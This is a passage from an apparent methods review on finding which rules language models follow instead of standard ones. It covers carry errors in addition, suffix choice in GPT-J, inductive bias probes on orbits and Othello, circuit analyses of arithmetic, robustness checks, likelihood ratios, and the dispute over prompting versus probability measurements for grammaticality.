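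The test cases should run from well inside the training range to well beyond it. If a model's training data is published, the tester can search it for the longest sums or the rarest uses of a word. For most commercial models the range is unknown, so the tester has to increase the property being tested, such as the length of a sum, in small steps until the answers change. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes recording the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. This is stricter than average accuracy, because a model that is right 99% of the time will probably fail at least one of a hundred problems. But a single chance error can lower the horizon a lot, so it should be reported alongside the accuracy at each size tested.

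Invented material can also test models outside their training range. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text. The models were given descriptions of the languages but no examples. A model that relied only on familiar word patterns would move towards different answers from one that followed the description, so even an imperfect result distinguishes the two explanations. For every rule, at least one of the five model set-ups tested clearly moved towards the described language, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

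The most valuable cases are those where named rival rules disagree. Suppose a tester suspects that a model drops every carry after the tenth digit, but thinks it may simply be bad at long numbers. These four sums differ from one another in as little as possible:

| Sum | Feature | Correct answer | Answer if the model drops carries after the tenth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2305213646 + 5142604135 | 10 digits, carry from the first column | 7447817781 | 7447817781 |
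| 412305213642 + 325142604135 | 12 digits, no carry | 737447817777 | 737447817777 |
| 412305213646 + 325142604135 | 12 digits, carry from the first column | 737447817781 | 737447817781 |
| 492305213642 + 325142604135 | 12 digits, carry from the eleventh column | 817447817777 | 717447817777 |

(Columns are counted from the right.) A model that is bad at long numbers should have trouble with all three 12-digit sums. One that drops late carries should fail only the last, and its wrong answer should be predictable. The last two sums have the same length and one carry each, so neither length nor the number of carries can explain a difference between them. The tester would need a few dozen sums of each type with different digits, since the model might get any one sum wrong by accident.

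Concepts should be tested the same way, but the correct answers have to come from people. If a model counts escalators as vehicles, a tester could check whether this is because they carry passengers by asking about ski lifts and lifts in buildings, which also carry passengers, and remote-controlled toy cars, which have wheels but carry nobody. A group of people should answer the same questions. Where they disagree, the model's answer can't count as nonstandard merely because it differs from the majority's.

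## Working out which rule the model follows instead

If a model counts escalators as vehicles, the standard concept doesn't describe how it uses the word, but we don't yet know which concept does. To find out, a tester needs a rival rule that predicts the model's answers to new questions. For example, if the model counts anything with a motor as a vehicle, it should also count food mixers.

A candidate rule has to be tested on new questions, because anyone can fit a rule to old answers by adding an exception for each answer the rule gets wrong. Thinking of the right candidate is often harder than testing it. Researchers have looked for candidates in the training text, in how a model learns from further examples, and in its internal computation.

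### Fitting rival learners to the training text

English turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but among those in -ive and -ous, some take -ity and others -ness ("sensitivity" but "assertiveness", "curiosity" but "nervousness"). Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could fit much simpler models to the same words and see which best predicted GPT-J's choice of suffix.

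One of these learners forms rules, such as "adjectives in -tive take -ity", and estimates how reliable each is. Given a new adjective, it applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other works by analogy. It stores all the examples and compares a new adjective $w$ with each of them. In simplified form, its support for -ness is

$$\sum_j n_j\, s(w,j)$$

where $j$ runs over the stored adjectives that have a noun in -ness, $s(w,j)$ measures how similar $j$ sounds to $w$, and $n_j$ is a weight. The learner computes the same sum for -ity and picks the suffix with more support. In one version, $n_j$ is always 1, so each noun counts once. In the other, $n_j$ is the number of times the noun occurs in the Pile. The rule learner also came in these two versions.

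The researchers then generated 50 made-up adjectives for each ending, such as "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither they nor their nouns occurred in the Pile. They took GPT-J's choice to be the noun it gave the higher probability, and averaged the results over 12 prompts. The table shows how often each learner's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Rules, each noun counted once | Rules, every occurrence counted | Analogy, each noun counted once | Analogy, every occurrence counted |
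|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All the learners always chose -ity for -able and -ness for -ish, so the first two rows can't distinguish between them. On the other two endings, analogy that counts every occurrence did best.

For the made-up adjective "pepulative", an analogy model's prediction depends on whether it counts each noun once or counts every occurrence. The rule learner predicted -ity because of the ending -tive. Of the nouns formed from real adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, so the analogy model also predicted -ity when it counted each noun once. But "manipulative" is very similar to "pepulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Counting every occurrence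 changed the prediction to -ness, which GPT-J also chose.

Hofmann and colleagues overstate their findings in concluding that they refute the idea that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule. The best learner still disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten of the variable words, compared with half for guessing. Some disagreement was inevitable because GPT-J's choice sometimes changed with the prompt. For words ending in -ive, the best learner's lead over the better rule learner was only 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. A different kind of rule learner might have done better.

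They also found evidence in real words. When only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the Pile, GPT-J prefers it more strongly if it occurs more than 100 times than if it occurs at most ten times. This held for all ten endings they examined, even the most regular ones. If GPT-J built regular nouns by rule and stored none of them, frequency should make no difference. However, a model could remember common nouns and still use a rule for new ones. Frequency mattered more for endings that vary more, as analogy predicts, but a model that combined memory with rules of varying reliability could show the same pattern.

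#### Whether people do the same

To find out whether GPT-J's behaviour was nonstandard, the researchers asked 22 native English speakers which noun they preferred for each made-up adjective. An analogy model that counts each noun once matched the majority's choice most often, for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J matched it for 63.2% and 50.3%, and GPT-4 for 44% and 40%.

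These results suggest that people and GPT-J both reason by analogy, but that a noun's frequency has more influence on GPT-J. That would be a good example of a deviation, since it predicts which new words people and GPT-J will disagree on. A second comparison also suggests this. People find rare words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", more familiar than other rare words, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities than the others.

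The comparison between GPT-J and GPT-4 is less secure. With 50 words per ending, the margin of error is about 14 points, so GPT-4 could have got its scores by guessing. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for its preference directly because they couldn't get its probabilities. The 22 volunteers came from a university community, whereas much of the Pile comes from the web, including informal discussions on Reddit. A larger sample of people who write that sort of text would be a better baseline.

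### Fine-tuning a model to see how it extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use what they call an inductive bias probe to look for a model's rule by testing what the model learns easily. They start with a hypothesis about the hidden state behind the model's inputs. In a board game, for example, the input might be a list of moves and the state the resulting position. They fine-tune many copies of the original model, each on a small dataset with a different set of labels that depend only on the state, and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs.

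Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. When the labels are 0 or 1, two scores describe the results:

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\ \big|\ \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\ \big|\ \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is the probability that the model gives the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB is the probability that it gives different predictions for two inputs that lead to different states. Both are averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs.

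Here is a small example. A counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each move takes it one step left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. There are four ways of labelling the two positions. Suppose we fine-tune two models on other sequences with these labels, and get the following predictions for our four:

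| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | Model A: R, RRL, RR, RRRL | Model B: R, RRL, RR, RRRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Each row has two pairs of sequences that end at the same position (R with RRL, and RR with RRRL), which makes eight comparisons. Model A's predictions agree in seven of them, so its R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. Each row also has four pairs that end at different positions, which makes 16 comparisons. Model A's predictions differ in six of them, four in the second row and two in the third, so its D-IB is 6/16, or 0.375. A model that always went by position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since half the label sets give both positions the same label.

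Model B scores 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB. It would get these scores if it grouped positions by which moves are legal next, because the counter can move either way from both position 2 and position 3. The two scores together can therefore be a clue to which rule the model follows instead. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

#### Planetary orbits

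In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its errors were thousands of times smaller than those from assuming that a planet stays where it is. They then fine-tuned it on quantities that depend simply on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, the state that determines their motion in Newton's theory. For numerical outputs like these, the probe compares how similar the model's predictions are for pairs of states with how similar they would be for a learner given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

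They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. To see which law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force doesn't even depend on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple learner that had the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

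Vafa and colleagues interpret this to mean that the transformer constructs a different law for each sample. But each sample consisted of 1,000 random points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. One fixed function can't follow different laws on random samples of the same data. The changing formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits the model's predictions. The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned model didn't use Newton's law, but it doesn't identify the rule the model used instead.

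A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests what the rival rule could be. It attributes part of the failure to how the original model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and the model never fully learned this. Without accurate positions, it could hardly work out distances or forces.

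Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise during training to make the models more robust. Models given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, much as Johannes Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Both rules predict orbits correctly, so a model that follows Kepler's rule makes mistakes only when it is asked about forces.

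Vafa's team also tried a small version of the force test on three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed because they didn't recognise the problem, not because they lacked the law.

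#### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB on the probe.

The researchers suspected that the networks grouped boards with the same legal next moves. To test this, they split D-IB by whether the two different boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they didn't, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the moves, their incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards.

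This is better evidence about the model's own rule than the force formulas are, because the researchers named an alternative rule and tested one of its predictions. But that alternative can't be the model's whole rule, because a model that went only by legal moves would have scored 0 on the first kind of pair.

Low scores also don't show that a model has learned little about the board. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.708 and 0.843, which is better overall than the trained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to predict which player had more tiles, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so training had taught it something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect. This may be because the probe assigns random labels to boards. A model that represents each square separately might give similar predictions for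 boards that differ in one tile, which would lower its D-IB.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals a rule or creates one

The probe tests a model only after fine-tuning has changed it. If fine-tuning creates a new rule, the results may be weak evidence about the original model.

Studies of what fine-tuning does inside a network have reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) concluded that fine-tuning generally makes small, local changes that barely alter a model's capabilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tested three fine-tuned models on one task and found that the parts that kept track of things mentioned in a text still did the same job after fine-tuning, though other parts now contributed too. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) chose mathematical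 tasks on which fine-tuning improved performance, and found that new mechanisms emerged, mostly through changes in the connections between parts.

The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement, since a model that can already do a task is unlikely to develop a new way of doing it. The probe falls between a familiar task and a new one, because its random labels are always new to the model but the model may already represent the states they depend on.

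The amount of fine-tuning data also affects the scores. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, its R-IB fell to 0.578 and its D-IB rose to 0.853. The number of training steps mattered much less. The scores therefore describe how a model learns from a particular amount of data, as Vafa and colleagues intended, so a tester can't read the original model's rule directly from them.

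Investigators should check that the model still shows the deviation after fine-tuning. If a model stops counting escalators as vehicles after learning 100 unrelated labels, the probe is no longer measuring the rule of interest. Testing the original model with the labelled examples in the prompt would also help, because this leaves the weights unchanged. If the prompted and fine-tuned models extrapolate in the same way, the pattern probably comes from the original model.

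### Reading the computation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to trace how it reaches an answer. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons respond to patterns and add to the result. The main experimental tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its internal values, copies them into a run on another prompt, and observes how the output changes.

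Addition is the best-studied case, and researchers have described it in two ways. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found what it calls a bag of heuristics in four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. The researchers used patching to locate the attention heads and layers that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the remaining parts of Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of its performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

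Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns, and the small contributions of the matching neurons together make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to categories of this kind.

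Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles on a circle, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after a full turn. That is the angle for 5, the last digit of 15.

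On the circle for 100, the answer is at 54°, which is the angle for 15 itself. But 14 and 16 are only 3.6° away, so a small error would give the wrong answer. The smaller circles help tell neighbouring numbers apart. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same advantage in a small transformer trained to add on a clock face, where a single circle also gives high scores to the numbers next to the right answer.

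Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' internal values for a number with values calculated from the circles and the line. In GPT-J, this restored the right answer almost as well as the original values did. They couldn't isolate the step that adds the two angles, and they say this may be only one of several methods a model uses.

The two descriptions are partly compatible. All even numbers are at the same point on the circle for 2, so a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to position on that circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the circles contribute but argue that the circle description leaves out many other heuristics.

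The most useful description for identifying deviations is the one that predicts the model's mistakes. Nikankin's team found, to their surprise, that wrongly answered problems matched more heuristic neurons than correctly answered ones. However, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on average for the wrongly answered problems. This helps explain why errors happen but doesn't predict what the wrong answers will be.

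Both studies used numbers that these models read as single tokens. Neither study shows how a model adds 35-digit numbers or what it does when it writes out its working.

### What an intervention has to show

Finding a pattern inside a model doesn't show which rule it follows, because the model may not use that pattern. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle when it reads their names, so it may answer by moving six steps round the circle. But it could also get the right answer by treating August as 8, adding 6, and converting 14 to February.

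To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues searched for the part of the model's internal state that carries the answer, once for questions about months and once for ordinary sums. They then copied this part from the August question into a run on an unrelated sum. If the model had gone round the circle, the copied state should have held only the month, which is the same for 2 and 14. The model output 14. Over all the questions about months, it output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never a month. (This includes cases where it added 100 to the sum, giving 114 instead of 14.)

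The result is convincing because only one of the two hypotheses predicted this specific answer. The search had also treated months and sums separately, so it can't have selected a part of the model just because copying it would produce 14. The opposite experiment worked too. When the researchers copied the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

Switching neurons off gives weaker evidence, because damage can spoil an answer for many reasons. To address this, Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the damage was specific. When they switched off the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The evidence would be stronger if artificially activating the neurons produced the particular wrong answers that the heuristics predict.

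A mechanism should also explain the model's errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 82% of the questions about months when the interval was at most a year, and most of its errors came when the count ran past December. It also failed on longer intervals, such as twenty months after October. But when Feucht's team copied the internal state from wrongly answered questions into an addition problem, the model gave the right total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have suspected that the model followed a strange rule for counting months.

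The researchers tested only one fairly small model, and the mechanism may be incomplete, since changing the answer by adjusting only the model's circles for numbers required an adjustment ten times as strong as the original signal. Converting August to 8 and adding 6 leads to the right month, so the unexpected method isn't a deviation in itself.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in what they can establish:

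| Method | Access needed | Main work | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting rival learners | The training text and the model's answers, ideally with probabilities | Extracting examples and building the learners | One learner predicts the model's new answers better than the others |
| Inductive bias probe | The ability to fine-tune the model | About 100 short fine-tuning runs for each hypothesis | The model readily learns functions that fit the hypothesis |
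| Reading the computation | The weights and internal values | Many experiments on one narrow task | A particular mechanism produces the answers to the prompts tested |

Only the last of these methods can show how a model reaches its answers, but it is the hardest to extend to a broad concept such as "vehicle". Rival learners are better suited to word forms and grammar, where a tester can extract thousands of clear examples from the training text. The probe works best when the tester has a precise hypothesis about the underlying state, as in a game.

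Outsiders don't have the training text or weights for most commercial chatbots. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the three commercial models they tested, so they put examples in the prompt instead. Outsiders can still ask questions to which the candidate rules predict different answers. This can identify the rule that best predicts a model's answers, but not the mechanism behind them.

With an open model, a tester can use fine-tuning to check the result of another method. If GPT-J gives more weight to nouns that occur more often, then fine-tuning it on many repetitions of "manipulativity" should push its choice for "pepulative" towards -ity. Fine-tuning it on the same number of different -ity nouns, each appearing once and none resembling "pepulative", should have much less effect. The opposite result would count against the analogy that best predicted its choices.

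All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right candidate rule. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only hypotheses that researchers supply. Nikankin's team likewise looked for patterns that people can recognise, and 9% of the important neurons fitted none of their categories. The best candidate tested can still be wrong, so testers should report how many new answers it fails to predict as well as its lead over the others. Any pattern in those failures may suggest a better candidate.

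## Telling a stable deviation from noise and test artefacts

If a model counts anything with a motor as a vehicle, it should say yes when asked whether an escalator is a vehicle and whether a food mixer is. But a model that says yes to most questions would give the same two answers, and one that guessed at random would give them a quarter of the time. Testers have to rule out explanations like these before claiming that a model has a nonstandard concept of a vehicle.

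### Six checks

The basic method is to repeat the test while changing one thing at a time, starting with the cheapest change.

| Check | Example | What it rules out if the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Ask the same question 20 times in new conversations | A chance draw |
| Reword | Ask "Is it wrong to call an escalator a vehicle?" | An effect of one phrasing, or a tendency to say yes |
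| Reorder the options | Offer "vehicle", "machine" and "building" in every order | A preference for the option in a certain position |
| Change the answer format | Ask for the word instead of a letter, or for a free answer | A preference for a certain letter, or an effect of the scoring |
| Change the surrounding task | Ask for a company's assets to be sorted into vehicles and other equipment | A habit limited to quiz questions |
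| Repeat on another day and model version | Run the same prompts a month later and on the next release | A temporary fault, or a quirk of one version |

A model whose answers change in one of these checks may still have a deviation, but a narrower one. For example, if it calls an escalator a vehicle only when the question mentions passengers, the rule attributed to it should include that condition.

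A few repetitions are not enough to tell a stable answer from chance. A model that answers yes half the time will give three yeses in a row in one test out of eight, but ten in a row in only one out of 1,024. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers differed from the model's majority answer for that sentence. They also counted how often the answer switched from one repetition to the next. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one switch, while alternating answers contain nine. Random answers would average 4.5 switches, so a very low or very high count suggests something other than chance, such as a change in the service halfway through the test.

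An answer can also be repeatable and still depend on how the tester asked the question. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot got a question about the volume of a flush wrong in all three runs in English and right in all three in Chinese. Someone who had only resampled the English question could have concluded that the model didn't know the answer. The two versions came from different exams, though, so language may not have been the only difference. Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues (2026), in *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, found that chatbots' answers about dentures varied between equivalent Turkish wordings, and also between sessions.

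Checking whether a model gives the same answer after the options are reordered requires a suitable baseline. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested seven small models on a signalling game in which they picked from a fixed list of options. A model that picks the same option 93% of the time, whatever the question, will give the same answer about 87% of the time after the options are reordered. Huynh therefore subtracted the agreement that each model's overall preferences alone would produce.

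The answer format mattered even more. When the models had to answer with a letter instead of repeating the option's text, their choices agreed across orderings no more often than chance. This held for all 32 combinations of model, question type and labelling, so a tester who used only letters would have seen only noise.

Even with full-text answers, the result depended on the scoring. "Moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, so adding up the tokens' log probabilities tends to favour the shorter option. Huynh also tried averaging over the tokens, and subtracting the log probability that an option has when the prompt leaves out the item in question. The scoring rules chose the same option only about 58–63% of the time. Noise from numerical rounding could also change an option's probability by about a quarter, which is enough to reverse a choice between two options that a model rates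 almost equally, even without random sampling.

Huynh tested the effect of the surrounding task by adding one sentence telling the models that the other player would consider every possible answer. This changed about one in six choices overall, but more than a third of the largest chatbot model's choices. A person might also choose differently after reading that sentence, so the change isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows that a result from one version of a task may not hold in another.

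Repeating a test on other days matters most for commercial chatbots, because companies can change them without notice. *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma* tested five chatbots on 60 true-or-false questions every day for 30 days, with and without extra context in the prompt. All five were right more than 85% of the time, and DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot were especially consistent. This is reassuring about day-to-day variation, but a new model version is a bigger change, since even two training runs on the same data can produce models that answer differently. Testers should therefore record which version they used.

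### Weighing a rival rule against random error

After these checks, a tester can calculate how strongly the answers support a particular rule. Suppose they give a model 50 different sums of 15-digit numbers, each with one late carry. The rival rule "drop every carry after the tenth digit" predicts one specific wrong digit in each sum. The model writes the predicted digit 41 times, the right digit 5 times and some other digit 4 times.

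One hypothesis is that the model follows the rival rule but sometimes slips. It then writes the predicted digit with probability 0.82 and each of the nine other digits with probability 0.02. The other hypothesis is that its errors are unsystematic, so each digit has a probability of 0.10. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed answers under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second:

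$$\frac{0.82^{41}\times 0.02^{9}}{0.10^{50}}=8.2^{41}\times 0.2^{9}\approx 1.5\times 10^{31}$$

The answers are about $10^{31}$ times as probable if the model follows the rival rule with slips. This ratio compares only two hypotheses, so it doesn't show that the rule is almost certainly right. The model might instead follow ordinary addition with slips, so that the right digit has probability 0.82, but the ratio in favour of the rival rule is then even larger, at $41^{36}$ or about $10^{58}$. However, if the carries in these sums all come from the twelfth column, the rule "drop every carry after the eleventh digit" predicts exactly the same answers as the rival rule, and the ratio between them is 1. Only sums with a carry from the eleventh column could distinguish the two rules.

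The calculation also treats the 50 answers as independent. If the tester had used only ten sums, asked each one five times and always got the same answer to the same sum, the evidence would be much weaker. Taking the fifth root of the ratio roughly corrects for this and gives about 1.7 million.

A tester should choose the rule and its probabilities using items separate from those used to test the rule. In the example, 0.82 is 41 out of 50, the value that most favours the first hypothesis. This hardly matters here, because if the tester had set the probability at 0.60 beforehand and divided the rest equally among the other digits, the ratio would still be about $5\times10^{28}$.

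Choosing the rule after seeing the answers can matter a lot when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a model writes digits at random, and the tester looks for the most common error of a fixed size, such as "three too high" (counting past 9 starts again at 0). In more than 40% of such tests, at least one of these errors will occur nine or more times in 50 answers. If one occurs nine times and the tester sets its probability at 9/50, the likelihood ratio is about 4 in favour of a rule that doesn't exist.

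Choosing the rule after seeing the model's answers can inflate the ratio far more than choosing the probabilities then. A "rule" that lists the 50 digits the model wrote would beat random error by a factor of almost $10^{50}$, but it would not predict the next sum. A sensible procedure is to use one set of sums to find the rule and estimate how often the model slips, write both down, and then calculate the ratio on a new set.

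### When consistency is not enough

A model can respond reliably to a question without responding to the feature the tester has in mind. Huynh's game was designed to measure this difference. The player knows a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to help a listener pick it out from 100 possible pairs. The player can only do this by choosing one option from a short list, such as sizes.

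"About the size of a football" fits the grapefruit and the faucet best, but it also fits many of the other objects. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits those two less well but leaves the listener with fewer plausible pairs. Because the game is simple, Huynh could calculate exactly how helpful each choice is to an ideal listener, on a scale from 0 (the worst option) to 1 (the best). On the 125 items in the main analysis, a player who always picks the description that fits best scores 0.691, and one who picks at random scores 0.459.

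Huynh scored each of the seven models with three scoring rules, giving 21 combinations. In all 21, the model's choices depended on the item, even after allowing for its general preferences. But in eight of them, its helpfulness score was indistinguishable from that of random choice, and this rose to 11 after a correction for multiple testing. One of the eight, which used an 8-billion-parameter base model, had the fourth-highest dependence on the item of all the combinations, but its helpfulness score was only 0.022 above random.

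The scores have a margin of error of about 0.06, so some of these models may be slightly better than random. The models are also all small. The largest has only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, although the paper describes them as spanning four orders of magnitude in size. Huynh has not yet collected data from people, who might not do especially well at this game either.

If a model gives the same answer about escalators in all six checks, something about escalators probably determines the answer, but it might not be the motor. A tester also needs to check whether the model does better on the quantity of interest than random choice would.

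### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

A long dispute about grammar shows how much a conclusion can depend on the kind of test. The three models that Dentella and colleagues tested between November 2022 and February 2023 judged only 57.2% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Their main problem was accepting too many sentences. They classified sentences as grammatical 74.7% of the time, although only half were.

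Sampling noise doesn't explain the models' tendency to answer yes. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85.0%, so noise had made the bias look smaller. A model could have this habit of answering yes whether or not it had learned the relevant rules of grammar, so the bias alone does not establish their conclusion that the models had not learned them.

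A tester can avoid this problem by measuring the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, for example by checking whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Asking the model which word is likely to come next also tests whether it can interpret a question about language and report an answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models. Measuring probabilities was nearly always at least as accurate as asking, and the two methods agreed less the further a question was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

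Hu, Mahowald and colleagues then applied this method to Dentella's sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every kind of sentence except those with clauses nested inside one another, where people had also done worse than chance.

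They also repeated the original questions with the exact instructions people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if not. The bias towards yes disappeared in all the models except the oldest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, but the two older models were still close to chance. The answer format therefore explains part of the bias, but not the older models' low accuracy.

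Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matching one, so models should be able to do so too. They also argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they could find classified only 58–60% of the sentences correctly. They also found that Hu's team had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct "C".

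The objection about coding is fair, and it is a good reason to read a sample of the raw answers. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to say such a thing. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make this precise with a simple model of how people produce sentences. A speaker has a message $m$ with probability $P(m)$, makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$, and could make any of $K$ different errors. For a correct sentence and a version of it with one error,

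$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{one error})}\approx\frac{P(m)(1-\varepsilon)}{P(m)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/K}=\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The probability of the message cancels out, so if $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $K$ is 10, the correct version of any message is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But if one message is a million times as common as another, a faulty sentence about the common one will be 1,000 times as probable as a correct sentence about the rare one. GPT-2, for instance, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. So a model that has learned the grammar perfectly could still fail the threshold test.

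The results fit this account. The models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

#### Newer models and a third measurement

The original dispute was about models that are now very old, but the two methods still disagreed in later tests. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared them on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Both methods were fairly accurate, but Cohen's kappa between them was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about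 81%.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers measured probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked, so a tester can't assume that probabilities are always the better measure. Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained with a different seed. They found no evidence of this, so a model's answers about its grammar don't seem to draw on special access to it.

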